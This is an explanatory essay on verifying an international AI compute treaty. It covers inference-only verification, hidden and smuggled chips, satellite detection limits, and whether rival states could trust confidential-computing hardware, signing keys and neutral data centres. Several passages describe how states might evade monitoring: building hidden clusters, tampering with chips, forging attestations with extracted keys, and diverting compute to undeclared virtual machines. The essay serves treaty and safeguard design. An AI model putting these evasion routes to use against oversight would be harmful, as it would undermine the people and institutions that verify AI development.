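Because inference is easier to check than training, some researchers want to start there. Under inference-only verification, the Verifier confirms that known chips are used only to run approved models. This could support a global pause on training while companies continue to serve their existing models. Training verification allows some training to continue and checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. A plan called AI 2040 proposes inference-only verification first and verified training later.

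One argument for that order is that inference-only verification would make a pause far less costly. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a self-described non-expert who posts as David (in Somerville) notes that the verification tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference-only verification would let those data centres turn back on.

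Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui does not call the approach useless or propose going straight to training verification. Inference-only tools suit an agreement that halts training on the monitored chips. If governments are willing to cap training but not halt it, these tools cannot verify the agreement they want, and the harder work of verifying training will have barely begun. Approved models can also write training data for a model on hidden chips, and a check on inference alone would not detect this.

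### Chips outside the regime

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute threshold falls, enforcement will first fail at finding hidden chips. The threshold will probably have to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. The smaller a hidden data centre is, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary building. Monitoring known chips does not become much harder, since the Verifier checks each one individually, and tracking new chips remains feasible while so few factories can make them.

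A search for undeclared work would start with large gaps in what is known about where AI chips are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet tied to a particular company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. At the speed assumed earlier, a million chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

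Satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. One classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Smaller clusters are harder to spot because a thousand H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

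How much this matters depends on the limit on training compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 10,000 chips need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives the Verifier time to find them. But one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in 29 days. The detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

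If states track new chips reliably, they only have to search for chips made before the agreement begins. Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These methods require little new technology and can expose both hidden sites and false declarations. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

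## Whether rival states could rely on confidential-computing hardware

Many AI chips already offer secure boot, attestation and confidential computing, so a treaty that used these features could take effect sooner than one that required new devices. But chip makers developed them for cloud customers. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company wants to keep its records from the company's staff, but it trusts the chip's maker and relies on the company to guard the building. Under a treaty, the Prover would control the building, and the chip's maker might be based in a rival state.

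A treaty could rest on the existing features only if all of these premises held:

1. The AI chips in use have the features.
2. The features withstand an owner who can open the machine.
3. A rival can trust the chip's designer, its factory and the keys that vouch for it.
4. Engineers can repair flaws that come to light later.
5. Monitoring will neither leak secrets nor become a means of coercion.

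### Which chips have the features

Nvidia's H100 belongs to a generation called Hopper. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, support confidential computing. Nvidia's many older data-centre chips do not. Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 and another that it shipped only half a million H100s that year.

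Large training runs pose another problem because they spread one job over thousands of chips. Ansari, citing earlier work, reports that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover jobs that use several chips. However, Harack and colleagues report that by 2025 Nvidia was advertising Blackwell as supporting confidential computing across large clusters at close to normal speed.

A treaty that included China would also have to cover Huawei's Ascend chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built, or announced plans to build, a version of confidential computing. This does not establish whether the Ascend chips now in use can produce an attestation that a foreign inspector could check.

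These gaps matter less if the Prover's own chips do not need confidential computing. External devices can monitor old chips, and in the schemes that Harack and colleagues propose, only the data centre that runs the Verifier's checks strictly requires confidential computing. Waiting for better chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that new governance features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them.

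### An owner with physical access

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of confidential computing, a cloud customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the machine's software but trusts it not to attack the hardware. A Verifier cannot trust a Prover not to attack the hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia also did not intend Hopper's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Shavit had already considered that owners might tamper with their chips, so inspectors examine the chips in Shavit's design.

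The features have a mixed record even against weaker attackers. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have had failures in secure boot. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A high count partly reflects how hard people have looked, so it does not prove that a design is hopeless. But Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware, and that Nvidia offered no rewards for reporting flaws. Security can improve, as it has on the iPhone. Ways around its secure boot were common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known ones now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

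Since 2025, researchers have also published practical physical attacks that extract secrets from TEEs, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them to a shared weakness that only a hardware change can fix. Well-guarded data centres give cloud customers some protection against these attacks, but under a treaty the guards would work for the Prover.

Stolen secrets would damage attestation more than secure boot. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's reports.

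Ansari argues that chips should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. Protections against companies and non-state groups only have to make cheating cost more than complying, but a state with a specialised chip laboratory could defeat almost any protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency also relies on detection. It cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material, but its inspections, cameras and accounting make diversion hard to hide.

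Random inspection works because a state would have to attack chips one at a time. Suppose a Prover with 100,000 chips secretly alters the 3,170 it needs for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the Prover needs to alter only one chip, the chance falls to 0.1%. Harack and colleagues warn that some attacks need only one altered device, such as using it to get inside a protected group of chips and read everything there. Random inspection is a poor defence against these attacks, so the most sensitive machines need constant guarding.

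Inspectors can also monitor machines between visits with cameras and motion sensors, which can reveal that someone has opened a machine without revealing what it computes. Chips can answer signed queries every few seconds, which leaves little time to alter them unnoticed. But AI chips often break down, so a missed answer is weak evidence of cheating. Inspectors also might not recognise skilled tampering at all, which is the larger uncertainty. Harack and colleagues consider even tamper evidence very difficult to achieve against a state that spends heavily on defeating it, and Ansari's argument rests on analogy rather than a test on AI chips.

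### Designers, factories and signing keys

Guarding a chip after delivery does not help if someone compromised it earlier. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, certify the keys in their own chips. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports without owning the chip. If the United States were the Prover, China would have to trust Nvidia never to help Washington do this. The United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way if China were the Prover and used Huawei chips. A Prover that buys foreign chips would worry instead that the maker has hidden a function in them for spying or sabotage.

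One remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust. Engineers from any country can read and test open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some open designs are already in commercial products. But an open design covers only a small part of the chip, and the rest remains secret. Baker and colleagues note that the Verifier would still have to confirm that the open part controls the chip and is not a decoy.

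Inspectors can check what a factory actually built by taking apart a random sample of chips. They strip away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuits and compare them with the design the maker disclosed. Baker and colleagues think laboratories could speed this up by working in parallel and examining only the security block. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful because a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, examination destroys it, and no known method can prove that two chips are identical.

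If a factory built a backdoor into a whole production run, testing a small sample of chips would be enough to find it, provided the laboratory could recognise it. Ansari regards this kind of backdoor as a more serious threat from states than attacks on single chips. If the factory altered only a few chips among thousands, they would probably escape detection. Even a perfect match between the chips and the design would show only that the factory followed the design, which might itself contain the backdoor.

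Attestation raises a similar problem for software, because the Verifier compares a chip's hashes with a list signed by the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier could make their own list by simulating a compliant start-up of the chip together and recording the hashes. The simulation would run inside a TEE to keep the Prover's code secret, so both sides would already have to trust the hardware running it. Malicious firmware could also report a false hash of itself, so inspectors might still have to examine the memory that stores the first code to run.

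The makers' control of keys is an even harder problem. Gloria Z considers it one of the hardest for TEEs in a treaty, with no settled solution. The parties could revoke the maker's authority to approve firmware and give it to the Verifier, or require signatures from several organisations. They could also use a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations, so that nobody has to install a key.

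### Repairing flaws

A chip maker can fix flaws in most firmware with a signed update, but not flaws in the circuits or in the code in permanent memory that runs first. Researchers have found such a flaw in Apple's chips.

Some chips also build their cryptography into circuits. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium that if such an algorithm becomes unsafe, owners have to replace the hardware. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so readers cannot tell from it whether attestation is affected. But a treaty might have to last for decades, so its designers have good reason to want algorithms they can replace without replacing the chips.

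Replacing chips is expensive. Baker and colleagues' figure of $120 billion was for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted would cost about $606 billion, and factories would need years to make the new ones. A Prover would be very unlikely to agree to that just because a researcher had found a flaw, especially if the researcher worked for the Verifier.

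The parties can respond more cheaply by revoking stolen keys, relying on other kinds of evidence for a time, or replacing only the few chips that run the Verifier's tests. But even a simple firmware update would need some diplomacy, because both sides must examine and accept the new version's hash. Gloria Z advises treating machines with the old version as insecure as soon as a fix appears, so a treaty would have to say what counts as compliance until both sides accept the new version.

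### Secrets and coercion

Evidence that reassures a Verifier may also help a rival's spies, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. They note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing, although totals over longer periods do not carry the same danger. Precisely timed sensor readings could also help a rival locate a hidden military data centre. Gloria Z adds that a chip's activity counters, which could help with compute accounting, can expose secrets from a TEE.

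Confidential computing offers a partial answer, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide everything about a test except an agreed result. The pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined showed that a government body and an AI company could run confidential safety evaluations with existing technology. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot did not show that the technology would protect either side from a hostile state. An evaluation of a finished model also cannot show how much compute went into training it, or what the developer's other chips were doing.

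Some questions may need human judgement, but people are harder to control than computers because nobody can wipe their memories. Harack and colleagues consider barring inspectors who have seen secret data from working for any state or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, inspectors might have to live in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable.

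If the hardware that monitors a chip can also disable it, it could be used for coercion. Ansari warns that this would give the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's data centres. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Negotiators could leave remote shutdown out of a treaty and use attestation only to gather evidence. But whoever signs a chip's firmware might be able to add a shutdown function later, so control of the signing keys matters here too.

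If a treaty includes enforcement, it could require several governments to approve each action. Requiring all of them to agree before a chip loses its licence would protect the Prover but also let the Prover's allies block any penalty. If the chips instead need regular renewals that all must sign, any one government could shut them down by refusing. Harack and colleagues add that if renewals require all five keys held in five places, destroying one key would stop every renewal. Majority voting avoids these deadlocks but allows the others to outvote the Prover. Ansari found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

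### How much should depend on the chips?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design uses network taps and isolated computers to gather evidence without relying on the security of the Prover's chips. Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of the institute's governance team but not on its behalf, is more hopeful about TEEs. Gloria Z calls them unacceptably vulnerable for a treaty today but thinks that open hardware and years of testing could fix many of the problems. Companies already have a reason to do some of this work, because customers want AI services that keep their data private, but they have much less reason to defend against a state that owns the machines.

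Gloria Z also notes that, even with better security, an attestation would describe only one virtual machine, so the operator could start another on the same hardware to do undeclared work. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 1% of the computing power, if diverted, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 116 days.

Baker and colleagues treat on-chip security as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, should be enough to check compliance by itself, so a treaty could survive the failure of one. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to offer the smallest margin of error eventually,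 but doubt that the current and next generations of chips will be secure enough.

Harack and colleagues want what they call verifiable confidential computing. Nobody else could see what the Prover computed, but the Prover could later prove exactly what it did and that it did nothing else. They describe two ways to come close to this, which share the same basic steps:

1. Both sides inspect the Prover's data centre and then monitor it, so that no hidden equipment or connection can carry data in or out.
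2. As the Prover's chips work, the system sends the Verifier hashes of the code and data, so the Prover cannot change its account later.
3. The Prover sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a second data centre on neutral ground.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the hashes and run the Verifier's secret tests on it. They release only the results and then delete the data.

One approach produces the hashes with the confidential-computing features in the Prover's AI chips. It could start relatively soon where chips have those features, but it depends on those features being secure. The other approach uses purpose-built network hardware, placed for example around each group of dozens or hundreds of chips. This hardware hashes all traffic passing through it and keeps a full copy for the Prover. It can monitor old chips and chips that nobody can fully inspect. The devices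 can also be simple enough to make in older factories, where both sides could oversee production. Harack and colleagues suggest running both systems at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate roots of trust.

The network-hardware approach still needs TEEs, because the neutral data centre uses confidential computing in both approaches, but it puts them in a safer place. A third country or an international body would run the centre, both sides would guard it, and nothing would enter or leave without their agreement. Neither side could easily open a machine in secret. If the chips had a flaw, those in one building would need replacing, instead of millions around the world. Both sides would still have to trust whoever designed the chips and certified their keys.

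The neutral centre would also be an exceptional target for spies, since it would handle the secrets of rival states. Harack and colleagues know of no public method for securing a data centre against the most capable governments, and they consider whether the neutral centre is feasible a crucial question for the field. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, but not today. Even then, the scheme could not by itself verify work that relies on outside tools such as the internet, which includes much of what AI agents do.
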